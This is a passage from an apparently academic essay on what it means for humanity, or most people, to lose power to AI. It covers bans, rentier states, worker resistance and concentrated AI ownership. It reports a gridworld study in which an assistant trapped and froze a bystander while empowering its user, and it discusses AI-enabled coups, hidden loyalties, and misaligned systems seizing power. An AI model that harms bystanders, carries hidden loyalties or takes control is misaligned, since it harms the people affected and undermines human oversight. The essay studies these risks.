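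As the electorate grows, average voting power falls in both models, but the change in the sum of everyone's voting power depends on the model. If each voter flips a coin, the sum rises from about 8 in the small electorate to about 800 in the large one. If each voter's chance of being decisive is inversely proportional to the number of voters, the sum stays about the same.

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) used pre-election polls to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. Even in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was only about one in 10 million. Yet Americans together still chose their president. Similarly, a person may be right that nothing she does will affect how AI develops, but this is weak evidence that people together can't affect it. Their collective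 power does depend on the options they have, however. An electorate choosing between two candidates with the same AI policy can't settle that policy by voting.

People can regain some individual power by forming a bloc. Leech says that Coleman later calculated a member's power as her power within the bloc multiplied by the bloc's power in society. Suppose that nine people decide by majority, and that three of them agree to vote among themselves first and then all support the winning side. If all nine initially choose a side by coin toss, each of the three has a 0.39 chance of being decisive, up from 0.27, while the chance for each of the six outsiders drops to 0.16. The average falls from 0.27 to 0.23, although the nine can pass proposals as easily as before. In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman shows that this pattern is general under a simple model. He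 calls it an unusual prisoner's dilemma because cooperating is selfish and harms the larger group.

### When a group has to hold back

An electorate can still reach a decision however many voters join it, but a group that needs all its members to refrain from something is more fragile. Leech recounts Coleman's example of farmers whose land adjoins a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, so each has complete power to initiate pollution and hardly any power to prevent it. This is the top row of the table, with pollution as the action. With five farmers, the stream stays clean in only one of the 32 combinations of their choices. Cleaning up the stream or stopping the pollution would probably need a majority.

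A ban on building a dangerous technology has the same structure if a single violation is enough to defeat it. Suppose each actor able to violate the ban complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the ban holds is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of actors, which is 0.60 for ten actors and 0.006 for a hundred. For the ban to hold with probability 0.95 among a hundred actors, each would have to comply with probability of about 0.9995.

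If the technology becomes cheaper and ninety more actors learn to build it, each newcomer gains an option and none of the original ten loses one. Individual power, measured by the options open to each person, has gone up. But the ten can no longer guarantee by themselves that nobody will build it. All hundred can still guarantee this together by refraining, so what they can jointly force is unchanged, though they are much less likely to all do so. A measure of individual power that included longer-term effects might also show a loss, because a disaster would leave everyone with fewer options.

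These figures depend heavily on the actors' decisions being independent. If the same event would lead all the actors to violate the ban, and all of them would otherwise comply, the ban holds with a probability of 0.95 however many there are. In a less extreme case, each actor independently complies with a probability of 0.999 when international relations are good and 0.754 when they are bad. If relations are good with a probability of 0.8, each actor's average probability of complying is still 0.95, but the ban holds with a probability of 0.80 for ten actors and 0.72 for a hundred.

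Competition can instead make a ban less likely to hold. A company may be more tempted to break the ban if the others comply, because it can then have the market to itself. With ten actors who each comply with a probability of 0.95, this can lower the probability that the ban holds from 0.60 to as low as 0.50. With a hundred such actors, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, so the reliability of each actor alone is a poor guide to the reliability of the ban.

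The argument also requires that one violation be enough to cause the harm. This is plausible for the release of a deadly virus, but many harms build up gradually. If the world can tolerate violations by up to a tenth of the actors, and we again assume independence, a ban succeeds with probability 0.91 for ten actors and 0.99 for a hundred. Having more actors now helps, because the share of violators is less likely to be far from the average. The ozone layer can survive some illegal production of the chemicals that damage it, which is one reason to be careful about using the success of that ban as a model for a technology that a single user could turn into a catastrophe.

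Enforcement can restore much of the power the group has lost. If inspectors stop nine out of ten attempted violations before they do harm, again independently, the probability that an actor causes a breach falls from 0.05 to 0.005. A ban on a hundred actors then holds with a probability of 0.61, about the same as an unenforced ban on ten. If inspectors stop 99 out of 100 attempts, that probability rises to 0.95. The fear of getting caught may also persuade more actors to comply. People who were individually unable to stop one another can gain that ability by setting up an inspectorate together.

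They also give the inspectors power over them, as Mann's remark about supervisors suggests. If the inspectorate could build the technology itself and nobody could stop it, the ban would be no more likely to hold than the inspectorate was to comply. With a 0.95 probability that the inspectorate complies, the ban would have at most a 0.95 probability of holding, even if the inspectors caught everyone else.

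## Whether most people ever had power to lose

A few governments make the treaties that ban dangerous technologies, and the inspectors who enforce those treaties answer to the same governments. Most people take no part in making or enforcing them. This raises a problem for warnings about AI even if groups can have power without being agents. The first premise of the no-subject argument is that being disempowered means losing power one had. If most people have never had any power over the things AI might take over, they cannot lose it.

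### The objection from unequal control

A small minority has always steered states, companies and technologies. Kings and ministers decided on wars, owners decided which machines to install, and most people learned of these decisions afterwards. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that a handful of corporations control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies. A farmer in Malawi has no influence over what these companies build, and she would have no less if an AI system replaced their directors. On this view, the people who would lose control are directors, ministers and generals, and "humanity will lose control" describes their loss as if it were everyone's.

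Under this objection, AI might harm the farmer, but the harm would not be a loss of control. The objection also rests on the assumption that some people do control technology. If Lee were right that nobody does, the elite would have no control to lose either.

### The dispute over the Anthropocene

Scholars have had a similar argument about the word "humanity" when writing about climate change and the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a major force shaping the Earth. In a 2009 essay, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that climate change forces historians to think of humans as a species, not only as members of classes and nations. *Beyond the Intimations of Mortality* quotes his remark that we can become geological agents "only historically and collectively". It took many people burning coal and oil for two centuries to warm the planet.

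Chakrabarty anticipated the reply that rich countries burned most of the fuel, and he didn't deny it. But he thought a history of capitalism alone would leave out the fact that all human societies, whatever their economic system, depend on conditions such as a stable range of temperatures. He claimed that even the rich could not escape if those conditions failed. He also said that people never experience themselves as a species, and that they warmed the planet without intending to. So his "geological agent" is not an agent in List and Pettit's sense.

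Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, object that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They criticise accounts that trace the burning of fossil fuels to evolved human abilities, especially the ability to handle fire, which is far too old and widespread to explain why some people built an economy on coal and others didn't. They think that talk of the species also hinders action, because if everyone is responsible, nobody in particular has to stop.

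Their criticism is about who caused the damage, whereas warnings about disempowerment are about who would lose power. These can be different people. If three landlords neglect a town's drains, it is wrong to say that the town neglected them, even though the whole town may be flooded. Similarly, one can deny that humanity is building advanced AI and still hold that nearly everyone could lose power because of it. The objection from unequal control holds only if the people who didn't make the decisions had no power of their own to lose.

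Delestrade (2026) argues in *Universality in the Climate Catastrophe* that Chakrabarty was entitled to use a universal category, but said too little about the particular people and circumstances it covers. People who warn about AI can likewise say that humanity would lose power, as long as they also say which people would lose which kind of power.

### Who speaks for humanity

In *Democratising Risk*, first posted in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related criticism of research on existential risk, including the risk from AI. Researchers in this field often speak of humanity as a whole, but Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's approach mostly reflects the values of a small and powerful minority. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an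 elite as a group that has decision-making power and would be unlikely to result from choosing people at random. They also ask who "we" refers to in Ord's claim that we will have time to think once we have steered humanity to safety.

Cremer and Kemp especially criticize how the field defines its subject. An influential early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts failing to reach the highest feasible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. By this standard, people who lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years, but made little technical progress, would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Presumably few of them would agree. Cremer and Kemp also point out that Ord considers AI the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommends research on how to build advanced AI safely rather than a moratorium or a survey of what citizens want,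 which gives no say to people who would prefer not to run the risk at all.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its chosen ends. But most people have never had much say in what an economy as a whole produces, and they have never agreed on any ends for it, so anyone who calls this a loss should explain whose ends they mean.

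However, Cremer and Kemp want more people to take part in deciding which risks are worth running. They don't claim that most people have nothing to lose. The people who raise an alarm may also not be the only ones in danger. A landlord who shouts that his building is on fire may be thinking of the rent, but the tenants should still get out. The charge of elitism is a good reason to check whether the warnings describe other people's losses accurately, but not to assume that other people have nothing to lose.

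### Why rulers have needed their subjects

The main reply to the objection is that people without any say in government have still had some power over their rulers, because states have relied on them to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in treating this reliance as a main reason states became more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had an incentive to provide schools and extend political rights. States could collect taxes only because most people paid without constant coercion.

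The reply also applies to dictatorships because, as Arendt pointed out, even the most violent rulers depend on people who can stop obeying. Police and soldiers can also stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Rulers therefore have to avoid antagonising these forces, and can't do too much harm to the part of the population their members come from.

People can have power without being in charge. Suppose a landowner has 100 tenants and needs at least 80 of them to bring in the harvest. The tenants don't choose what he plants or who inherits the estate. One tenant can't hurt him by refusing to work, but any 21 together can ruin the harvest. If the landowner knows this, he may lower the rent to keep them content, so together they have some power over him. If he then buys machines and needs only ten workers, it would take 91 tenants to stop the harvest. If the machines need no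 workers at all, even all 100 tenants can't stop it by refusing to work. The tenants have then lost this power, even though they were never in charge.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI could do the same to citizens in several ways at once. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were productive. Automated police and weapons would reduce the number of people who could refuse an order, and AI systems that interpreted the law would leave less to the judgment of human officials. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. The argument depends on AI, unlike them, eventually being able to do nearly everything that rulers need people for.

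It also needs a distinction, which Kulveit and colleagues don't draw clearly, between losing a benefit and losing power over whoever provides it. A farmer who ploughs with horses has a good reason to feed them until he buys a tractor. The horses are then much worse off, but they haven't lost any power over the farmer, because they could never have bargained with him by refusing to work. Similarly, a government might build schools because it wants engineers, even if nobody demanded them. If AI makes human engineers unnecessary and the government closes the schools, people lose a benefit, and children who can no longer learn a trade lose power-to. But nobody has lost power over the government unless people could have withheld something to keep the schools open.

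The dependence argument therefore answers the objection only where people could have refused to work, pay or fight. Refusing has often been difficult, because tenants who refuse may lose their homes and those who might join them have to trust one another. But a ruler who fears a revolt may make concessions before anyone has organised one, so people can have some power over him even without a union or leader.

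Some people also have more of this power than others. The landowner can do without any 20 of his tenants. If he has already decided which 20 are least useful to him, their threat to leave would achieve nothing. Young children, prisoners and people in refugee camps are in a similar position, since few governments rely on their work or taxes. And a government that needs its own citizens may not need the citizens of other countries. The farmer in Malawi can have some power over her own government but none over an AI company in California.

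### What oil-rich states can show

Rentier states have long depended less on their citizens than other states do, because they live largely on income from outside, such as oil revenue, and have little need to tax their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence for their argument. When people pay no taxes, they take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of important groups such as the army. If this is right, something like the landowner's machines already exists and has had the effect that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

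Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes states less democratic, and a simple comparison between countries can't settle it. If most oil-rich states turned out to be autocracies, that might be because oil freed their rulers from having to bargain with taxpayers. But bad government might also have come first and left those countries dependent on oil because nobody was willing to invest in anything else there. A better test would follow the same countries before and after they found oil, and compare them with similar countries that never found any.

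Timing may matter too. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. It is only one case, but it suggests that oil may help rulers withhold political rights more than it helps them take away rights people already have. If AI worked the same way, it would threaten people who are still hoping for a vote more than people who have had one for generations. However, Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on them as workers and soldiers, so we can't infer from its history whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed them for anything.

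The same is true to some degree of every oil state. Oil can replace taxes, but it can't guard a palace or run a ministry. AI might eventually do both, so it could reduce people's leverage much further than oil has. In one respect, AI looks less threatening to citizens than oil does. Governments often own the oil, whereas private companies would earn most of the profits from AI, and the government would have to get its share from them. It might then depend on the companies as it once depended on taxpayers. This wouldn't restore the taxpayers' leverage, but it would limit what the government could do.

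Oil states are an even poorer guide to what could happen to humanity as a whole. A government that sells oil abroad may need its own people very little, but it still depends on foreign customers, most of whom earn their money by working. Nobody has observed an economy that doesn't need people. In the United States, as Kulveit and colleagues note, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Research on oil can help to show whether governments treat their citizens worse when they need them less, but not what happens when hardly anyone needs human work anywhere.

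### Whether people would resist

People who see that they are losing leverage may try to keep it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues and others for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. He says their accounts include many processes that reinforce one another but none that slow the decline. He attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

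Jedlička finds precedents for workers' resistance in English history. Luddite textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites. He also expects the outcome to vary between countries. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and could soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese government has enough control over its economy to restrict how companies use AI. If he is right, a uniform loss of power across the world seems less likely.

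Jedlička's most original suggestion is that people may react to advanced AI before it exists. If enough people expect AI to take over their work and their institutions, they may prevent it, which would make the prediction self-defeating. A bank run is the opposite case, because customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the prospect of AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Like Jedlička, who complains that the scenarios lack sociology, Hobson (2023) says in *Existential security* that the study of existential risks has had relatively little to do with sociology and social theory.

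Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they give several reasons why this might fail. A state with enough AI could predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence the law and public opinion. Countries that held back might fall behind those that didn't.

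Some remedies could also make matters worse. If the state pays an income to everyone who has lost a job to AI, these people can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. A government with the authority to protect people from manipulative AI-generated content would have more control over what they read and hear. In each case people would rely more on the state while AI might be weakening their influence over it.

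These are serious difficulties, but the argument about security forces only works once a government has automated them. Until then, someone has to build, pay for and deploy the machines, and other people can try to prevent this. Jedlička is right that a scenario should cover this period, but his examples are less helpful in showing who would win. He concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that some paths may still end in the kind of disempowerment that gradual scenarios describe. His critique is a reason to think this outcome less likely and the path to it less smooth, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

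Whether workers can resist AI by striking depends on when they act. Suppose that ten occupations each do a tenth of a country's work, and that AI replaces one of them every year. After three years, the members of three occupations have a strong reason to protest, but striking would achieve nothing because nobody needs their work. The other seven could still halt most of the economy, but they have kept their jobs, and cheap AI services may even have made them better off. All ten occupations could strike in the first year if people acted on what they expected, but if people wait until AI has replaced them, those with a grievance will never have the leverage of a strike.

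Jedlička's point about anticipation therefore matters more than his examples of machine-breaking, because it gives people a reason to act while they can still withhold something. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI acted while their employers still needed them, but they didn't threaten to stop working. It is also unclear whether people in less exposed jobs would give up something they value now to prevent a loss that may be years away.

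The dispute about resistance also raises a problem for the objection from unequal control. Someone who dismisses the warnings can't consistently say both that ordinary people have never had power and that they would stop AI from taking it away, because if they could stop it, they have power now. Those who give the warnings have a similar problem, since the more they stress how easily companies and governments can already override everyone else, the less power they can claim most people would lose to AI.

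### How much power the baseline must contain

People have lost power if they have less power of some kind than they had before, even if they never had as much as others or enough to steer a country. The tenants meet this condition because 21 of them could stop a harvest, although the landowner made every decision about the estate.

Inequality limits how much power most people can lose, and it would be misleading to describe their loss as if they had once directed civilisation. But a small amount of power can matter greatly to the person who has it. The threat of a ruined harvest may be all that protects the tenants from eviction, and losing that threat would count as a large loss on an index that gives most weight to the least powerful.

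Whether people had power to lose also depends on which power is meant. Most adults have some power to earn a living and arrange their own lives, so they clearly have that to lose. Most can also join with enough others to withhold something that a government or an employer needs, though this power is very uneven and often dangerous to use. Only a few people have had a noticeable influence on how companies develop AI. If control of humanity's future means choosing common goals and reliably achieving them, it is doubtful that anyone has ever had it, including the elite. The objection therefore succeeds against a warning that humanity will lose this kind of control, but not against more modest warnings.

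However, defining disempowerment as a loss from a baseline leaves out people who are prevented from gaining power in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that became democracies after about two generations, partly because they had to educate their people and strengthen the rule of law. If AI had freed their rulers from this need in 1960, the people of both countries might never have gained a free vote. In the strict sense they would not have been disempowered, because they would not have lost a power they already had. By Bales's looser standard, which compares people's influence with what they would otherwise have had, their loss would have been very large. Millions of people live under governments that don't answer to them, and for many of them the most serious effect of AI could be that they never gain power.

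## When a few people gain through AI and most lose

AI could also give a few people more power than anyone has ever had, while most people lose the little they have. The readings of "humanity" disagree about whether humanity would then have lost power. Four cases bring out the disagreement:

- AI systems make all the large decisions, such as which laws to pass, what to build and whether to settle other planets. No human being can change these decisions.
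- One person commands all advanced AI systems, and they do what she wants.
- Ten thousand owners share this command and decide by majority vote.
- One person gives the orders and the systems obey, but she relies on AI advice that she can't check.

The table shows whether humanity has less power over large decisions than it has today. In every case, everyone lives comfortably, and the people who aren't in command have nothing they could withhold from whoever is.

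| Reading | AI systems decide | One person commands | Ten thousand owners command | One person commands but can't check the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative, plain sum | Yes | No, if she gains enough | No, if they gain enough | Depends on whether the advice is honest |
| Aggregative, inequality-averse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint ability | Yes | No | No | Depends on whether people must know how |
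| Group agent | No | No | No | No |
| Disenfranchisement | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

If we measure humanity's power by simply adding up each person's power, the total falls when AI systems decide, because nobody has any influence left to add. The total rises if one person commands and can choose among more futures than all of today's voters, ministers and company directors combined, as it did when one of ten people gained 190 options. It can also rise with ten thousand owners. The case is harder to judge when the commander can't check the advice she gets. If she orders cleaner rivers and gets only a false report of clean rivers, her order had little effect. If the advice is honest, she gets cleaner rivers, although she can't confirm that the advice was good.

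An index such as the sum of −1/x shows a loss in every column, because the gains of one person or ten thousand can't make up for what billions lose. But this holds only if the index covers just influence on the large decisions. Suppose each person has ten options today, two of which concern public affairs. AI systems then take over public affairs and give everyone twelve new everyday options, so each person has twenty. Each person's term in the index improves from −0.1 to −0.05, so an index that strongly favours equality shows progress even though nobody has any say in how the world is run.

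On the joint-ability reading, humanity keeps its power whether one person or ten thousand owners are in command, because a group can do whatever any of its members can do. A commander who can't check the advice she gets is like the people with a safe whose combination nobody knows. Some order would probably produce almost any given result, so people can still bring that result about in Collins's and Pauly's sense. If ability also requires knowing which order to give, they have lost it.

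On the group-agent reading, humanity loses no power, because it isn't an agent today and so has no power of this kind to lose. A sole commander wouldn't turn humanity into an agent either. Pettit allows a single leader to speak for a group, but the group's members have to act on what the leader declares, and here the AI systems act instead. The ten thousand owners may well be a group agent, but most people don't belong to it.

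For disenfranchisement, the first three answers follow from the definition, since Bales counts even a dictator's whims as human influence. Humanity is clearly disenfranchised when AI systems decide, with one possible exception. In a footnote about extinction, Bales remarks that people might make a plan for AI systems to carry out in their absence, and that humanity would then in a sense be directing civilisation. One could say something similar of the comfortable people in the first column if everyone had voted on a constitution for the AI systems before handing over control.

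The last column is unclear because Bales's definition and one of his footnotes suggest different answers. The definition depends on whether AI systems play the key role in determining how society develops, which they might if the commander always follows their advice. But in the footnote, Bales writes that AI systems which steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want, don't disenfranchise humanity, though they raise similar issues.

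### Rule by one person

The joint-ability and disenfranchisement readings have the awkward implication that humanity keeps its power when one person commands everything. Suppose that person dies without an heir, and her systems keep making decisions by themselves. Nobody else's life changes that day, and nobody else loses any influence, because they had none. But on the joint-ability reading, humanity has just lost all its power over the large decisions. The same is true on the disenfranchisement reading, unless the systems are still following her plan. If someone later seized control of the systems, humanity would get that power back, though most people would gain little from it.

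This refutes the two readings if they are meant to explain why people in general should worry about losing power to AI. Eight billion people who can no longer influence their rulers in any way have plainly lost something, and a reading that excludes their loss leaves out part of the warning.

But the readings may answer a different question. If one cousin forces all the others out of a family firm, the firm is still in family hands. A bank may need to know that if it is checking whether outsiders have taken over, but it is no comfort to the other cousins. Similarly, disenfranchisement concerns whether human beings still shape the future, not which of them do.

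A human ruler may change her mind, and she will probably want the Earth to remain habitable for humans, which an AI system might not. But human rule can be very bad. Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of society from people losing democratic control of it. He also mentions that a group of people might use AI to seize power and so disempower "all other humans", but he sets this possibility aside because his paper is about AI systems that seize power themselves.

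The joint-ability reading can describe their loss if one asks what everyone except the commander can do together, rather than what all people can. Wang's result implies that if the commander has full control over a decision, everyone else together can neither force it nor prevent it. One can also ask how few people have to refuse before the rest can no longer settle anything. The answer is one for the sole commander, and five thousand for the owners if a decision needs the votes of more than half of them.

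The wording in Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suits this approach better than talk of the species does. One premise of his argument is that AI systems' pursuit of power will permanently disempower "~all of humanity", where "~" means "nearly". This can be read as a count of people, and a world with one human ruler would meet the description. The abstract instead mentions the "full disempowerment of humanity", which such a world might not meet. The difference hardly matters for Carlsmith's own argument, in which misaligned AI systems gain the power and no human ruler remains, but it matters a great deal when someone borrows his wording to describe what a few people might do with AI.

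### How a few people could take command

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* that AI could end would-be dictators' dependence on soldiers and officials, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize a state. They describe three dangers. A leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. People inside an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its AI systems, which would remain when governments and armies adopted those systems. Or a few people might have much more capable AI than anyone else and use it to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

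Proposed remedies include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for more than one group. All of these would prevent one person's orders from being enough to take power, as the need for human soldiers and officials used to do.

Ownership could become concentrated without a coup. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell points out, following the economist Thomas Piketty, that the wealth of the rich tends to grow faster than that of the poor. The rich save more of their income and also earn higher returns, because a large fund can hire better managers and has more investments to choose from. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned especially high returns for this reason. While this continues, heirs own a growing share of capital. But Trammell says concentrated ownership makes incomes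 unequal only if capital earns a large share of all income. Capital would earn such a share if AI did most of the work.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a possible future in which a few "immortal trillionaires" own most of the resources in the reachable universe. It quotes a description of the best version of this world as a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where hardly anything ever changes. Everyone has a high standard of living, but a person without much capital has no chance of affecting the world beyond her social circle.

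These people would be about as comfortable and as powerless as those in the four cases. But concentrated wealth alone wouldn't give ten thousand owners command of AI, because a government that could still tax them or take over their companies would also have a say. The owners would also need to control the government or become independent of it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Someone who gains through AI may not intend to take anything from anyone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained AI assistants in gridworlds with two simulated people, a bystander and a user the assistant was supposed to help. Each person earned a reward by reaching a star. Both could stand on the star at once, so one could succeed without stopping the other.

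The assistant didn't know what either person wanted. It learned to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating what would happen if the user moved at random. They also tried three simpler objectives, based on how many positions the user could reach or how varied those positions were.

In one layout, the assistant pushed a box to one side, which increased the user's empowerment but trapped the bystander in a hallway. Stepping out of the way would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did. The bystander lost influence in three other layouts: one where the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, one where it had no body and could move any box, and one where it could also freeze the bystander for four steps at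 a time. The assistant learned to freeze the bystander more and more, although its objective concerned only the user. The results were similar for all four objectives.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first layout by moving the key and the star. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block the hallway with the box. All 110 versions share one floor plan, which the researchers designed with a narrow passage and with the user stuck in a corner, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. A newer version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, covers 400 gridworlds. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 per cent of them, depending on the conditions. The effect therefore isn't limited to one floor plan, but its frequency varies widely with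 the surroundings and with what the assistant can do.

The newer version also includes a theorem about when the bystander loses overall. Compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Suppose the trained assistant makes η more choices that help the user at the bystander's expense, with later choices counting for somewhat less. Each of them costs the bystander at least δ, and everything else that the trained assistant does differently benefits her by at most ε. Then her loss is at least

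ηδ − ε

If each of three such choices leaves her 2 units worse off and the benefits total at most 4, she loses at least 2 units overall. This simple arithmetic identifies what one would have to measure, but it doesn't predict how often an assistant will face such choices.

When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. She earned more reward and the user earned less. An unweighted sum would still let the bystander lose a great deal if the user gained enough. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the method would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

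Both people in the experiment are simple programs that plan a path to a goal in a gridworld, so the result may not carry over to billions of people who can complain, bargain or sue. But the assistant did only what its training rewarded, and it still left someone with fewer options. If ten thousand owners each had such a loyal assistant, everyone else could lose power even if none of the owners wanted that. They would lose it to the owners rather than to AI systems with aims of their own.

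### Whether the winners would keep their power

A defender of the species-level readings could reply that rule by a few people would not last, because AI would eventually take power from them as well. If so, losses for most people would be an early stage of a loss for everyone. The reasons for expecting this differ for a sole ruler and for many competing owners.

A sole ruler would depend heavily on AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* comments that anyone who attempts such a coup must trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. Misaligned systems, which pursue goals their users don't share, could then keep the power for themselves. But the comment also notes that if AI systems took over a country for someone and then handed it to him, that would be some evidence that they do what people tell them to. The evidence would be much weaker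 if the systems still needed him for something.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure to hand decisions over to AI, which applies mainly when there are many owners. A company that checks every decision its AI systems make may lose business to one that doesn't. The work may also be too fast and too complex for anyone to check. They predict that people who give in to this pressure will replace those who resist it. They separate this from the more familiar worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group, and mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

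Even weak competitive pressure can change who is in charge. Suppose that half of all capital belongs to owners who check their systems' decisions and earn 5 per cent a year, and the other half to owners who don't check and earn 10 per cent. If everyone reinvests everything, the owners who check will have only about 9 per cent of the capital after fifty years. They could avoid this if all owners made an enforceable agreement to check. Ten thousand people would find this easier than eight billion, and a sole commander has no competitors, so she can be as slow and careful as she likes.

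The researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues for the same conclusion in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* by comparing humanity to the feudal aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats controlled most of the capital and the political system, so they seemed ideally placed to profit from an economy that needed huge investments. But within one or two centuries they had become a minor force or an irrelevant one.

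He gives three reasons. Factories and railways replaced land as the main form of capital. Most of the growth went to new firms, and investors could not buy a share in all of them, just as nobody today can invest in every start-up. Landowners knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they couldn't raise the rent enough to capture all of the industrialist's profit. If AI systems could own property, they could likewise keep and invest part of the wealth they produced.

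Millidge claims that people will lose their dominant position if even a small part of the value goes to AI systems. If 1 per cent of people's capital passed to AI systems in each round of investment, people's share would halve after about 69 rounds. This might be only relative disempowerment, since people could still become much richer.

The share of capital that people keep depends on how much of the returns on it goes to AI systems. Suppose that people start with all the capital, and that AI systems get a fraction λ of the returns on people's capital and keep all the returns on their own. When total capital has grown by a factor of G, people's share is G^(−λ). If λ is 1 per cent, people still own 87 per cent after capital has grown a millionfold. If λ is 50 per cent, they own 0.1 per cent. Millidge therefore overstates his case when he says that anything short of perfect capture makes it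 essentially impossible to retain ownership. But he also thinks that established owners probably captured less than half of the value in the Industrial Revolution and probably capture less than half today, and at that rate people's share would fall rapidly.

His last reason applies even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders usually know far less about a company than its managers do, and can do little beyond preventing the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and harder to understand, so people might remain the legal owners long after they had lost practical control, in the same position as the commander who can't check her advice.

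Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed the history in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another answered that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. The British record doesn't fully support either claim, because the wealth of hereditary peers began to fall substantially only between the world wars, and they remained rich.

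Another reader pointed out that aristocrats were individuals, not a class with a common interest in stopping industry. Many gained personally by investing in factories even as the aristocracy declined. This fits the warning about AI fairly well, since each owner may profit from giving AI systems more freedom while owners as a group lose control.

The best reply to Millidge came in the same discussion. If people learned to build AI systems that were fully loyal to their owners and as productive as any others, aristocrats who held a certain share of the capital would have the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. No manager would deceive them or keep anything back, and they would know as much as their competitors. In *Machine Intelligence and Capital*, Paul Christiano similarly observes that machines, unlike people, can probably be owned and kept under control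 by whoever produced them.

This reply answers the comparison with the aristocracy only if loyal systems are as cheap and capable as the alternatives and nobody resorts to violence. Another participant doubted that owning capital would be enough, because an AI system that is good at dealing with people could persuade owners to accept bad bargains. A perfectly loyal adviser might protect its owner from this, but she can't rely on that protection if she can't check whether the adviser is loyal.

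Even if the reply succeeds, loyal AI would keep humans in power, but only those who own it. Everyone else would find it much harder to regain any power, because the AI soldiers and officials would never change sides. The technical success that best protects humanity from AI could therefore make the rule of a few people permanent.

### Losses to other people and losses to AI

Growing inequality among people is not evidence that humanity is losing power to AI. The usual argument is that AI will concentrate wealth in a few hands, so most people will lose power, so humanity will lose power. The last step is valid if "humanity" just means most people. But it doesn't follow that human beings will no longer shape the future, because if ten thousand owners had loyal AI systems and everyone else had lost power, those owners would still be shaping it.

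Millidge's comparison shows how easily the two get mixed up. The aristocrats lost their position to industrialists, who were also human. By the standard of disenfranchisement, humanity lost nothing, and on any index that favours equality it may well have gained. The history is evidence that owners sometimes lose control of an economy, but it takes further argument to show that AI systems would take that control.

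People also make the opposite mistake and read a warning about humanity as a whole as a complaint about the rich. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* now opens with a note saying that many readers thought its main concern was inequality among people, when its greater concern was "humanity's collective position". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) But the note also says that AI will make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. At least some of those powers are people, so the note still leaves it unclear whose position would get worse.

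In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the distribution of wealth among humans may be "the wrong question" if AI systems and robots can multiply without limit and do all human work. He asks why anyone should assume that people would keep their capital or their ability to make meaningful decisions. He is right that economists who study such a world often assume this without argument. Distribution matters much less if owners lose control, but if they keep control, it decides whether most people have any power at all.

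These confusions largely disappear if a warning says who would lose which power, and to whom:

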